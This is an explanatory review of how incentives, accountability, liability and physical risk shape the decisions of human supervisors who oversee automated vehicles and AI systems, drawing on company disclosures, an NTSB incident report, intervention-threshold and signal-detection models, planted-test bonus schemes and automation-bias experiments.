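# How pay, accountability and personal risk affect the safety decisions of people who supervise automated systems

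## The supervisor's job and what is at stake for them

Many automated vehicles, ships, aircraft and AI systems have a human supervisor who watches the system and can correct, stop or override it. The supervisor must notice when the automation fails and act in time. Engineers have long studied how displays, alarms and workload affect this. Supervisors' pay, managers, legal liability and sometimes their own physical risk aboard the vehicle might also change how closely they watch and how readily they step in. There is less research on these influences, and it is more scattered, across economics, psychology, law and accident investigation.

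### From the driver's seat to the control room

A test driver in a self-driving car, for example, sits behind the wheel and watches while the software steers and brakes. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) introduced in April 2026, lists what the driver must monitor: the car's surroundings, how its steering and brakes respond, and how the automated driving system reacts to the road. The driver must also be able to take over immediately.

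The driver supervising an automated car rarely has to take over. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used DMV data to report that the developer Nuro recorded 244 takeovers in 157,561 test miles in 2025, or one every 646 miles. At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 26 hours of watching between takeovers, or more than three full shifts. For Waymo, now the largest robotaxi company in the United States, the 2019 figure was one in 13,182 miles, according to Royal Holloway's *New research outlines the role of the remote operator* (2021), which would be about 13 weeks of full-time driving at the same speed. Many takeovers are precautionary, so real dangers are rarer still. The driver has little time to respond to one, because a car travelling at 35 miles an hour covers about 51 feet every second.

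In a control room, the same person could have either of two quite different jobs, remote driving or remote assistance. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance. BSI (2023), the British standards body, also counts watching the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention as remote driving, so someone who only watches a screen, ready to press the stop button, is a remote driver too. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European vocabulary of automated driving, states that a remote driver has the authority to overrule the automation. In remote assistance, as BSI defines it, the person supplies information or advice when some event calls for it, and the car does all the driving.

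Remote assistance is the usual arrangement for American robotaxis and driverless trucks. Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless trucks, and six other companies described it in letters to the US senator Edward Markey, who was investigating them. The letters are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can check few of the details. Assistants answer questions and suggest or approve paths, with two exceptions. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but wrote that nobody had used it outside training. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This ratio works only because the assistants do not watch the cars. When a request arrives, an assistant looks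 at the scene, replies, usually within seconds, and returns to a common pool to wait for a request from another vehicle.

A remote assistant supervises only when the software sends a request for help. Unlike a test driver, who can catch a failure that the software has not detected, an assistant will probably never see it.

### Two kinds of error

A supervisor can err by failing to step in when they should (a missed intervention) or by stepping in when the automation is performing safely (a needless intervention). An assistant who only answers questions can make both errors, by telling a car to proceed despite a hazard or to wait for no reason.

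The two differ greatly in how easily people notice them. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. No crash occurred, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The bus had cameras that record vehicles failing to stop, and the school district had already reported several such incidents that school year. Without cameras, the trip would have looked like any other. Waymo logs every interaction and audits a sample, so its reviewers might have found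 the wrong answer, but the outcome would have given them no reason to look for it.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred missed hazards ends in a crash. A supervisor who misses ten hazards has about a 90% chance of seeing no crash, and may reasonably conclude that they are doing the job well.

When a supervisor stops a car needlessly, passengers feel it at once, traffic builds up behind the car, and the company's software records who did it. Aurora links each remote session to the specialist's user ID, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts. These records don't prove that the stop was needless. To establish that, someone has to work out what the car would have done if left alone, which takes effort and often guesswork, so it is much easier to count all interventions together.

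Companies testing autonomous vehicles in California drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles* (2026). For years, the state required such companies to report every "disengagement", meaning any deactivation of the automated mode. The total included both takeovers made out of caution and takeovers from a failing system. California DMV explains in its statement of reasons that it dropped the measure because it gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report takeovers that respond to a system failure. They must also report immobilized vehicles and hard braking, as the department announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This is fairer to cautious drivers, but a missed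 hazard that did no harm enters these statistics only if it caused one of the listed events.

After a crash, investigators go through the last seconds frame by frame, and a missed intervention may become the best-known thing the supervisor ever did. In ordinary weeks, though, caution often causes small problems that others can see, while inattention rarely has consequences this serious.

### What the supervisor stands to gain or lose

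A supervisor's personal stake has several parts. It matters who controls each part and whether it depends on the decision itself or only on the outcome.

The supervisor's employer, either the operating company or a contractor, sets their pay. A flat hourly wage is the same whatever the supervisor decides on a given day. A bonus for completed trips would make every stop cost the supervisor money, and a bonus for a year without crashes would depend on outcomes that are mostly luck for any one person. The amount of pay also matters, because a well-paid supervisor with no comparable job to go to loses more if dismissed. Markey asked fourteen questions, none of them about pay, so the letters contain little on it. Aurora said that its specialists are eligible for an annual bonus and company shares, but did not disclose what the bonus depends on. Shares give a specialist some reason both to prevent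 a crash and to keep the trucks moving, though one person's effect on the share price is tiny.

The company also sets performance targets, and it can score a decision against them before anyone knows the outcome. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time. Motional, another robotaxi developer, measures whether each session is completed successfully and how long an assistant takes to connect and resolve a request. Software can time every session, but someone has to review an answer to know that it was correct, and Waymo's team leads do this only for a sample of events. An assistant who hurries therefore gets a better time in every session but risks a bad mark only when a reviewer picks that session. Whether this leads assistants to rush depends on how much weight managers give to speed, which neither company disclosed.

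Managers decide on discipline, and they can impose it for a mistake that hurt nobody. Waymo decertifies an assistant instantly for a mistake and requires retraining before they return to live work. Tesla takes people off duty for coaching when an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility responds to a badly handled session by simulating the event and counselling the person privately, and it dismisses them if the problem persists or is severe enough. All of this depends on someone finding the error, which is most likely when the error causes a crash.

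Fatigue is a delicate case because only the supervisor knows about it early. May Mobility describes taking a tired assistant off duty as non-disciplinary, and Aurora promises no retaliation for fatigue reports. Tesla does not require operators who report fatigue to keep working, but it also warns that driving while drowsy or fatigued means immediate removal and possibly dismissal. A tired Tesla operator therefore has to guess which policy will apply.

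Legislatures, prosecutors and courts impose legal liability. Some offences require no harm, such as passing a stopped school bus in Texas, but serious charges and lawsuits usually follow an injury or a death. A supervisor's reputation depends on colleagues, future employers and journalists, who judge only what they hear about. Crashes damage it, and a habit of stopping the car too often may as well, but a hazard that nobody noticed seldom does.

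A supervisor's physical danger depends on where they sit. A test driver is in the car when it crashes, a condition known as shared fate, while a remote operator is not. But only some accidents put the test driver in real danger. In a collision with a pedestrian, a driver inside a heavy car is much less likely to be hurt than the pedestrian.

### How the company's interests reach the supervisor

The operating company's stakes may differ from the supervisor's. The company earns money when vehicles carry passengers or freight, and it pays for every supervisor on shift. After a crash, it can face lawsuits and lose customers and its permit. Under the new California rules, the DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and police can cite driverless cars for moving violations. The fines may matter less to the company than the other consequences. Philip Koopman, a specialist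 in automated-vehicle safety, said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that keeping count of the tickets might be enough to motivate one.

Publishing takeover figures exposes a company to criticism. Consumer Watchdog used Nuro's figures, which had worsened from one takeover in 2,044 miles in 2024, to argue against confidence in a planned robotaxi service. A company that expects such headlines has a motive to reduce takeovers, and it can do so by improving the software or by making its drivers reluctant to take over. Readers cannot tell from the figures which of these a company has done, and the figures are not evidence that Nuro made its drivers reluctant.

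Any such pressure has to reach the supervisor through concrete arrangements such as targets, rosters and staffing. Rosters vary between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, three or four days in a row. May Mobility's work 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Waymo's assistants can log out when tired, and the software passes their tasks to someone else, while Tesla's operators need a team lead's approval for breaks beyond those scheduled. Short staffing also adds pressure, because a long queue of waiting cars hurries an assistant even if no manager mentions speed. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote that it will take robotaxis out of service when its remote staff are too busy, so a shortage would reduce the company's service instead of making staff work faster.

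Logging is a third route, since it determines which of a supervisor's actions a manager can see and potentially dismiss them for. Supervisors who work through a contractor, as Waymo's assistants in the Philippines do, also answer to a firm whose own contract may reward something slightly different. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, and outsiders cannot calculate an error rate without that number.

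### What an incentive cannot change

Studies of supervisors repeatedly describe two habits, automation bias and automation complacency. Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of checking for oneself, which leads people to follow wrong advice or miss what the system did not flag. An assistant at Motional, for instance, often receives a proposed plan along with the request and may approve it because it is already there. Automation complacency means monitoring a system less because it has usually worked. For example, a test driver in the fourth uneventful week looks at the road a little less. Remote work may encourage something similar. Waymo wrote that its software resolves the vast majority of its own requests before an assistant answers, so assistants have some reason to think that their answers seldom matter.

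Incentives can plausibly act on both habits, because both are partly a matter of effort. A supervisor with more to lose from a miss may look longer or check the proposed plan against the camera images, and may be more willing to press the button while still unsure. But trying harder won't reveal a hazard outside the camera's view, and being more willing to act won't help a supervisor who has never learned what a failing sensor looks like. Supervisors also can't shorten the delay in the connection, whatever bonus they are offered. Markey's office found average one-way delays between vehicle and assistant of 100 to 300 milliseconds or more, and at 35 miles an hour a car travels about 15 feet in 300 milliseconds. The company could buy better cameras, more training or a faster connection, so the same incentive may reduce these problems if it applies to the company instead of the supervisor.

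The wrong answer in Austin shows why the difference matters. The NTSB gave no reason for it in its preliminary account. The assistant may have glanced and guessed, hurried to keep handling time down, or misunderstood "active signals", or the image may have been poor or out of date. Higher stakes might have prevented a careless glance but would not have fixed a poor image. If the assistant was hurrying, the existing incentives may have contributed to the error.

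### The evidence available

Direct evidence on how stakes change supervisors' conduct is thin, and each kind has its own weakness. Researchers can use theoretical models to derive when a person who weighs the consequences would step in, but the results depend on assumptions about what that person knows and wants. In laboratory experiments, they can isolate the effect of an incentive by assigning it at random, but the participants are volunteers playing for small sums, and nobody gets hurt. Comparisons of remote and on-board operators bear directly on distance and danger, but the two groups usually also differ in their equipment and their view of the road. Contracts and laws establish which stakes a supervisor formally faces, but not whether those stakes change anyone's behavior. An accident investigation can reconstruct a single case in great detail, including the pressures involved, but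 because it begins from a failure, it can't establish how often supervisors under the same pressures fail. Workplace records cover real jobs and wages over long periods, but employers who change pay often change training, staff or equipment at the same time.

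## What theory predicts about when a supervisor steps in

Economists and engineers often model a supervisor as someone who compares the downsides of acting and not acting, then picks the option with the smaller downside. Supervisors don't work this out explicitly, but the model gives definite predictions about which changes in pay or liability should matter, and experiments and records can test them. A supervisor has to decide how closely to watch and whether to step in given what they have seen. The second decision is simpler, so it comes first here.

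### The intervention threshold

Suppose that a supervisor has looked at the scene and puts the probability that the automation is failing at p. A needless intervention would cost them c, perhaps in complaints or a worse performance score, and a missed intervention would cost them m. Stepping in is a mistake only if the automation was working, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c. Staying out is a mistake only if the automation was failing, so its expected cost is p × m. Stepping in is therefore cheaper when

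p > c / (c + m).

This fraction is the intervention threshold, and it can also be calculated from the costs to society. In a hypothetical case, a needless stop costs everyone affected about $10 in delay, a crash costs $1 million, and one missed hazard in a hundred ends in a crash. The average missed hazard then costs $10,000, or about a thousand times as much as a needless stop. The threshold is therefore about 0.1%, so the supervisor should stop the car if the chance of a hazard seems to be at least one in a thousand.

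The supervisor's own losses can be very different, because most misses do them no harm. If a crash would hurt them 900 times as much as a needless stop, and one miss in a hundred again ends in a crash, then m is 9 when c is 1, and their threshold is 10%. Whenever the probability of failure is between 0.1% and 10%, the supervisor does best by letting the car drive on, although everyone else would be better off if it stopped.

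The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the operating company multiplies the supervisor's costs for both kinds of error by ten, the threshold stays at 10%. The company could lower it to 0.1% by raising m from 9 to 999, or by cutting c from 1 to about 0.009, in which case the supervisor would lose almost nothing by stopping needlessly.

Companies that count all interventions together, as California's old disengagement reports did, may in effect charge the supervisor for each one, justified or not. Call this charge k. Stepping in now costs k + (1 − p) × c, and the threshold becomes

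(c + k) / (c + m).

If c is 1 and m is 9, a charge of 4 raises the threshold from 10% to 50%, and a charge of 9, equal to m, raises it to 100%. The supervisor then never gains by stepping in, even when certain that the car is failing, because they lose as much by intervening as they would from a miss.

Paying people to intervene has the opposite effect and is easy to overdo. A credit of 0.9 for every intervention lowers the threshold from 10% to 1%, and a credit of 0.99 lowers it to 0.1%. A credit of 1 cancels the cost of a needless stop, so the supervisor loses nothing by stopping the car all the time. A company that doesn't know c precisely would struggle to set the right credit.

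The formula also predicts that a test driver in the car will have a lower threshold for stepping in than a remote supervisor with the same pay. If the danger to the driver's own body makes a miss 90 units worse, m rises to 99 and the driver's threshold falls to 1%, while the remote supervisor's stays at 10%. This difference should disappear when only people outside the car are in danger.

### How incentives change what the supervisor catches

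The threshold is a special case of signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to describe how an observer tells a signal from noise. The theory separates the observer's sensitivity, written d′, which is how well they can tell signal from noise, from their criterion, written β, which is how strong the evidence must be before they respond. A criterion of 10 means that they respond only when what they see is at least ten times as likely if there is a signal as if there is none.

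Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out the standard formula for the best criterion. Translated to supervision, with P as the share of situations in which the automation fails, it is

β = (1 − P) / P × c / m.

Supervisors should demand stronger evidence before stepping in when failures are rarer and when a miss costs them less relative to a needless stop. If a needless stop costs the supervisor c and a miss costs m, a supervisor who follows this rule steps in once the probability of failure reaches c / (c + m), which is equivalent to odds of c / m. A charge of k on every intervention raises the required odds to (c + k) / (m − k), because the supervisor pays it for justified interventions as well as needless ones.

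The table applies the formula to the three sets of costs above. It assumes that the automation fails in one situation in 1,000 and that the supervisor has a d′ of 3. This value represents a sharp observer and is the top of the range that Douer and Meyer plot.

| Costs the supervisor acts on | Threshold | Criterion (β) | Failures caught | Needless stops per 1,000 safe situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
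| Society's: 1 and 999 | 0.1% | 1 | 93% | 67 |
| Their own: 1 and 9 | 10% | 111 | 47% | 1 |
| Their own, plus a charge of 4 | 50% | 999 | 21% | Fewer than 0.1 |

The supervisor is equally able to tell a failure from normal operation in every row, so incentives alone cut the share of failures they catch from 93% to 21%. The last column shows why a company might not notice this drop. A supervisor who acts on society's costs makes about 70 needless stops for every failure they catch, and a manager who reads that record without knowing the costs could easily conclude that they are bad at the job, while the supervisor in the bottom row almost never stops the system.

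These figures depend on the assumed costs and on a d′ that nobody has measured for this job. An observer with a lower d′ would catch fewer failures if they acted on their own costs, and would make more needless stops if they acted on society's.

### How much the supervisor decides

Douer and Meyer built the ResQu model to measure how much of an outcome the person determines and how much the automation does. Their example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves a human operator to decide whether to fire. They measure the uncertainty about whether the system will fire as entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. The operator's share of causal responsibility is the fraction of that uncertainty that remains once one knows how the automation classified the object. The share is zero for an operator who always follows the classification, because knowing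 the classification settles the outcome, and 100% for an operator who ignores it.

A rational operator in this model uses two criteria, a lenient one after the automation reports a target and a strict one after it reports none. The same applies to someone supervising a car whose software can warn of its own failures. Suppose the software detects 90% of failures and gives a false warning in 1% of safe situations. If failures occur in one situation in 1,000, the probability of failure is about 8% after a warning and about 0.01% when there is no warning. A warning alone justifies a stop at society's threshold of 0.1%, but not at the supervisor's threshold of 10%. When the software gives no warning, the supervisor needs other evidence of failure about ten times as strong as they would need if the car had no warning system. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a sensible response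 to a good alarm.

The payoffs in the ResQu model can be those of the operator, the designer who sets the automation's criterion, or the organisation that uses the system. Douer and Meyer first assume that the operator and designer want the same things. The operator's share then depends mostly on the relative ability of operator and automation to tell targets from non-targets. It falls below 20% when the automation's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and below 10% when the automation's sensitivity is triple. They then let the operator's and designer's preferences differ. If the two criteria are more than a factor of ten apart, the operator's share at the same threefold advantage rises to between 40% and 50%, because an operator with different priorities gives less weight to the automation's advice, however accurate it is.

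Giving the human more influence does not necessarily make the system safer. If the designer programmed the software to serve society's interests and the supervisor acts on their own interests, the supervisor uses much of that extra influence to ignore good warnings. But if the designer put smooth rides above all else, the supervisor's different priorities are a safeguard.

Influence also seems to affect how people feel about the job. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested the model in a laboratory and found that the share of responsibility it assigned to participants predicted both how much they contributed and how responsible they felt. A person who supervises excellent automation may thus feel only slightly responsible for the result, even if a court would hold them fully responsible. Douer and Meyer suggest that people in this position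 may lose motivation or interfere more than they should to feel involved.

The sharp threshold is unrealistic because it implies that people always choose the better action, even when its advantage is tiny. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, replaced it with a probabilistic model in which people usually choose the better action but choose almost at random when two actions are nearly equal. From this model they derived a score for how reasonable a past decision was. The best available action scores 1, and the score of any other action falls exponentially with the utility lost by choosing it.

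The score depends heavily on whose costs are used. If a supervisor stays out when the probability of failure is 5%, their own costs of 1 and 9 give an expected cost of 0.45 for staying out and 0.95 for stepping in. Staying out is therefore the best action and scores 1. With society's costs, staying out has an expected cost of about 50 and scores close to zero. Investigators would have to choose which costs to use before calling the decision unreasonable. Similarly, Douer and Meyer cite research in which bank staff's fear for their standing and reputation affected how they handled fraud alerts. A clerk who lets a suspicious payment through for that reason may be acting sensibly by their own costs.

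### Why better automation makes vigilance harder to buy

So far we have assumed that the supervisor checks for problems equally hard whatever they are paid. In practice, checking takes effort, and a supervisor has to decide how much effort to make before knowing whether there is anything to find.

Let p now be the share of tasks on which the automation makes an error. The company pays a bonus b for each error the supervisor catches. Checking carefully costs the supervisor e in effort and raises their chance of detecting an error by d. Careful checking then earns them p × d × b per task on average, so it pays only when

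b ≥ e / (p × d).

Suppose a careful check costs the supervisor the equivalent of $2 and raises the chance of catching an error, if there is one, by 50 percentage points. If the automation errs on 1% of tasks, the bonus for catching an error must be at least $400 to make the check worthwhile. If it errs on 0.01% of tasks, a hundredth as often, the bonus must be at least $40,000, a hundred times as much.

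The company's average spending does not rise in this example. At the lower error rate, a careful supervisor catches one error in every 20,000 tasks, so a $40,000 bonus still works out at $2 a task, provided that a careless supervisor catches nothing. But a supervisor's pay now depends more on chance. They may work for months without earning a bonus, and have to trust the company to pay when they do. The company has to check that each claimed error was real, because a $40,000 bonus gives supervisors a strong reason to present a needless intervention as a caught error.

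Spending does rise if the company can see only whether the final result was right, because it must then reward every correct result, including the great majority that the automation would have got right by itself. A careful check raises the chance of a correct result by only p × d, so the reward per correct result must again be $400 or $40,000, and the company now pays it on nearly every task. A bonus for each trip without a crash has the same problem.

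Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company may respond by delaying its adoption of better AI, by going without human checks and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Each response can be rational for the company even when a person and an AI together would have produced the best results.

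The summary also describes how building AI with predictable weaknesses could reduce the problem. Suppose the automation errs on 0.01% of tasks overall, but all the errors fall within a recognisable 1% of tasks. The error rate within that group is then 1%. Under the formula, the bonus drops from $40,000 to $400, and the supervisor needs to check only one task in a hundred. For a robotaxi, this might mean that nearly all the software's errors happen on flooded roads.

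Effort also affects whether a supervisor accepts a suggestion. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A correct answer earns a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty, and working it out costs effort. The person should accept the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort / (reward + penalty).

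With a reward of 6, a penalty of 4 and an effort cost of 1, the last term is 10 percentage points. Someone who would be right 89% of the time should therefore accept the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time. They rely on the AI too much even though they know exactly how accurate it is, because the improvement isn't worth the effort to them. Holstein and colleagues show that a bonus for correct independent answers removes the distortion if it equals the effort cost divided by the person's chance of being right, which is about 1.12 in this example.

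Unlike the intervention threshold, this condition depends on the absolute size of the stakes. If the reward and penalty are both ten times as large, the distortion shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1. Theory therefore predicts that raising all the stakes together will make supervisors look harder but will not make them more willing to act on a given suspicion. An experiment that records only how often people intervene could not separate the two effects.

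Some direct evidence supports the idea that people try to save effort. In an online fact-checking experiment described in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement, so people who put in less effort do not always trust the AI too much.

### Planted tests

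Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalised the contracting paradox and proposed a remedy in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They study data labelling, in which an AI suggests a label and a paid worker accepts or corrects it. The final label is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker fails to notice. If the AI gets 0.01% of labels wrong, a worker who catches half the errors raises accuracy from 99.99% to 99.995%. Pay has to rise extremely steeply with accuracy for such a small difference to matter to the worker.

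Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. Even if pay can follow any rule based on accuracy, including random spot checks and bonuses for long correct runs, they find that the payment must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the linear bound rises a hundredfold, while the logarithmic bound doubles for a worker who is indifferent to risk.

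The second proof also requires a single pay schedule to work at every error rate. A company could do better by adjusting its schedule as the AI improved. For example, it could pay for error-free runs of about 100 tasks when the error rate is 1% and about 10,000 tasks when it is 0.01%. At the lower rate, however, it would have to verify 10,000 answers before paying anyone, and workers who knew they had already made a mistake would have no reason to be careful for the rest of the run. Neither result covers a bonus paid only for caught errors, because such a bonus depends on what the AI did as well as on the final answer.

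The remedy is to plant errors. On a random fraction of tasks, the company shows the worker a suggestion it knows is wrong and pays a bonus when the worker corrects it. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The worker cannot tell which tasks are tests, so they have to check all of them. In the bonus formula, the planting rate replaces the AI's error rate. At a planting rate of 2%, with the same effort cost of $2 and improvement of 0.5 in detection, the bonus must be 2 / (0.02 × 0.5), or about $200, and it stays there however good the AI becomes. A careful worker now earns a bonus about once in every 100 tasks instead of once in every 20,000, and the company can easily verify the catch because it planted the error and already knows the right answer.

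Planted tests should also lead supervisors to step in on weaker evidence. A supervisor who expects a test in 2% of situations has reason to suspect a problem far more often than one who expects only real failures, in one situation in 1,000. If missing a test is as bad for them as missing a real failure, the best criterion for the supervisor in the second row of the table falls from 111 to about 5. That supervisor would catch about 83% of failures instead of 47%, without looking any harder, but would also make about 20 needless stops per 1,000 safe situations instead of 1. A company that introduces tests must therefore be prepared to tolerate more false alarms.

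All this depends on planted errors looking like real ones. In an appendix, Yin and colleagues consider workers who can partly recognise the tests. The required bonus then depends on how likely the worker thinks it is that a task that looks ordinary is a test. If subtle clues lower that estimate from 2% to 1.6%, the bonus must rise from $200 to $250. If workers can identify every test before making any effort, they will check only the tests, and no bonus will help.

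Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make the tests. The company can alter a correct suggestion, which is easy but may produce unnatural errors, or it can reuse past AI mistakes that a person corrected. Reused mistakes look genuine because the AI really made them, but they may be less useful for catching new kinds of failure, and there are few of them when the AI rarely errs. Remote assistance suits this approach reasonably well, since a company could replay a stored request to an assistant without any vehicle depending on the answer. A test driver is much harder to test, because a real steering fault on a public road is dangerous and a simulated one is difficult to disguise.

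The scheme also assumes that workers know the planting rate, the bonus and how much their effort improves detection, and that they respond rationally. In tests by Yin and colleagues, it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 80% on survey data and roughly 70% on protein data. However, the researchers simulated the workers and programmed them to respond to incentives. The scheme still outperformed the alternatives when the simulated workers made only a quarter to three quarters of the predicted effort, so it can tolerate some error in predicting motivation. It is unclear whether a bored person watching a screen would respond in the same way.

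### What incentives cannot reach

A company can reward only what it can measure. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee who divides their effort among several activities. If effort on one activity makes effort on another harder, a stronger reward for the measured activity draws effort away from the unmeasured one. They concluded that the employer may do best by paying a flat wage when the unmeasured activity is important enough and the employee would do some of it without being rewarded for it. Holstein and colleagues warn that incentives for people who work with AI can also draw effort away from unmeasured activities.

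Remote assistance fits this model well. As described earlier, Waymo times every session but reviews only a sample of answers. Suppose that looking for ten more seconds would prevent a wrong answer in one session out of 100, and that reviewers check one session in 20. The extra time would then save the assistant from a bad mark once in 2,000 sessions. An assistant who cares only about their scores would take that time only if a bad mark hurt at least 2,000 times as much as being ten seconds slower. Managers could review more sessions, or they could stop scoring speed, which would cost nothing to administer.

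Planted tests can cause the same problem. If the fault is always in the object that the software has highlighted, a supervisor who wants the bonus will study that object and neglect the rest of the picture. Tests need to cover the kinds of failure that matter, including those the software does not flag. Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the easily measured work to one employee and the rest to another. A control room could have some people answer requests quickly while others watch for problems with no speed target.

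A company or court could try penalties instead of bonuses, but a penalty works only up to the amount a person can lose. Steven Shavell, a legal economist, called people who cannot pay for the harm they cause "judgment-proof" and showed in 1986 that liability gives them too little reason to be careful. Suppose a supervisor has $10,000 to lose and is fined for every missed error. By the effort formula, with the same $2 effort cost and 0.5 improvement in detection, a $10,000 fine makes checking worthwhile only if the automation errs on at least 0.04% of tasks, or one in 2,500. If errors are rarer than that, a larger fine does not help because the supervisor cannot pay it.

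The intervention threshold has a similar limit. If a needless stop costs the supervisor $100 and they cannot lose more than $10,000 for a miss, their threshold cannot fall below about 1%. To reach society's threshold of 0.1%, the cost of a needless stop must fall to about $10. Protecting supervisors who stop the system needlessly can therefore lower the threshold even when fines for misses cannot go any higher. Prison, dismissal and physical danger are not limited by a person's savings, but of these a company can impose only dismissal.

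Contract theorists often assume an even stricter limit, called limited liability, under which payments go only from the employer to the employee (Duetting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024). The employer can withhold a bonus but cannot impose a fine, so it has to pay for all the vigilance it wants.

These limits affect who should be liable. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares the liability of AI developers with that of the operators who use their systems, and concludes that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the AI. Higher damages will not make an individual monitor more closely if they already stand to lose everything they own. The part of the damages they cannot pay might do more good if it fell on someone who can prevent the error in another way. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*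 (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) analyses how to divide liability when a manufacturer first decides how many situations its AI can handle alone and a human user must deal with the rest. The manufacturer's liability can then affect how often anyone needs to intervene, which a penalty on the supervisor cannot do.

### What the models leave out

Unlike the supervisors in these models, real people don't adjust their criterion perfectly. In the experiments reported in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, people shifted their criterion in the direction that rewards or expectations favoured, but not far enough to maximise their reward. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a more extreme case, in which participants had almost no useful memory to go on and would have done better to follow a simple rule that avoided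 the worst kind of error. They still made that error at least 25% of the time on average, despite feedback after every trial. Results were similar when they faced a personal financial penalty. If supervisors behave like this, the harm from bad incentives and the benefit of good ones are probably both smaller than the table suggests.

Fatigue is also hard to fit into a fixed formula. Each check takes more effort when a supervisor is tired, so a bonus that was sufficient in the morning may be too small by the afternoon. Tired supervisors also check less effectively, and no bonus can fully reverse that. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their measures can fail when fatigue or learning changes how a person performs over time. Habit causes a different problem, because someone who has approved a thousand suggestions in a row may approve the next one without making a decision.

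The costs could include fear and professional pride, but nobody knows how large these are. A supervisor who would be ashamed to miss a child in the road, even if nobody found out, has a higher m than their contract implies and may check carefully without a bonus. Fear of a crash also raises m, but fear of a manager's anger raises c, and a frightened supervisor may freeze. A bonus may weaken pride by making vigilance seem like something people do only for money, in which case the formulas overstate its effect.

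Finally, the models assume that supervisors know how often the automation fails. Supervisors who estimate this rate from experience will often get it wrong. If the automation fails in one situation in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a supervisor will see no failure in their first 1,000 situations, and they may well conclude that the system is safer than it is. Underestimating the failure rate by a factor of ten changes the criterion by about as much as a tenfold cut in what the supervisor personally stands to lose from a miss. A company can correct this mistake by telling its supervisors the true rate, without changing anyone's pay.

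## Experiments on accountability and blame

An operating company can change what its supervisors stand to lose without changing their pay. It can tell them that they will have to justify their decisions to someone who can reward or punish them. Psychologists call this expectation accountability. In the threshold model, accountability could give supervisors more to lose from a missed intervention, a needless one, or both, depending on what they expect to be asked about. It could also make them check more carefully. Researchers can test these effects easily by telling some participants, chosen at random, that they will have to explain their decisions.

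### Students on a simulated flight

The best-known experiments come from a programme that the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran with NASA in the 1990s. Students used a screen with four panels. In the first, they used a joystick to keep a symbol of their aircraft on a moving target. In the second, they followed the aircraft across a map and pressed a button whenever it passed a marked point. In the third, they watched gauges and pressed a button when an indicator entered a red zone. In the fourth, an automated aid announced these events and recommended a response.

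In *Automation*, Skitka reported an experiment in which 80 students, given no accountability instructions, worked through 100 events in a little over an hour. Half had an automated aid, which sometimes failed to announce an event and sometimes gave wrong advice. The researchers called missing an unannounced event an omission error and following wrong advice a commission error. The aid gave no message on six of the events, and the students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average. Those without it, who had to watch the gauges and the map themselves, missed only 0.18 of the same six. On six other events, the aid's advice contradicted the gauges or the map, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it every time, and only one student never did.

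Blind faith in the aid does not explain these errors. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right, and the students on average estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, lower than the true 94%. They could have avoided every commission error by glancing at another part of the screen. Students with the aid still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so removing the aid would not have been a good remedy.

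Skitka, Mosier and their colleague Mark Burdick used the same simulator to test accountability in an experiment published in 2000. They told one group of students that they would have to justify their overall performance. Three other groups expected to justify the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses or their tracking with the joystick, and a fifth group did not expect to justify anything. Students accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors.

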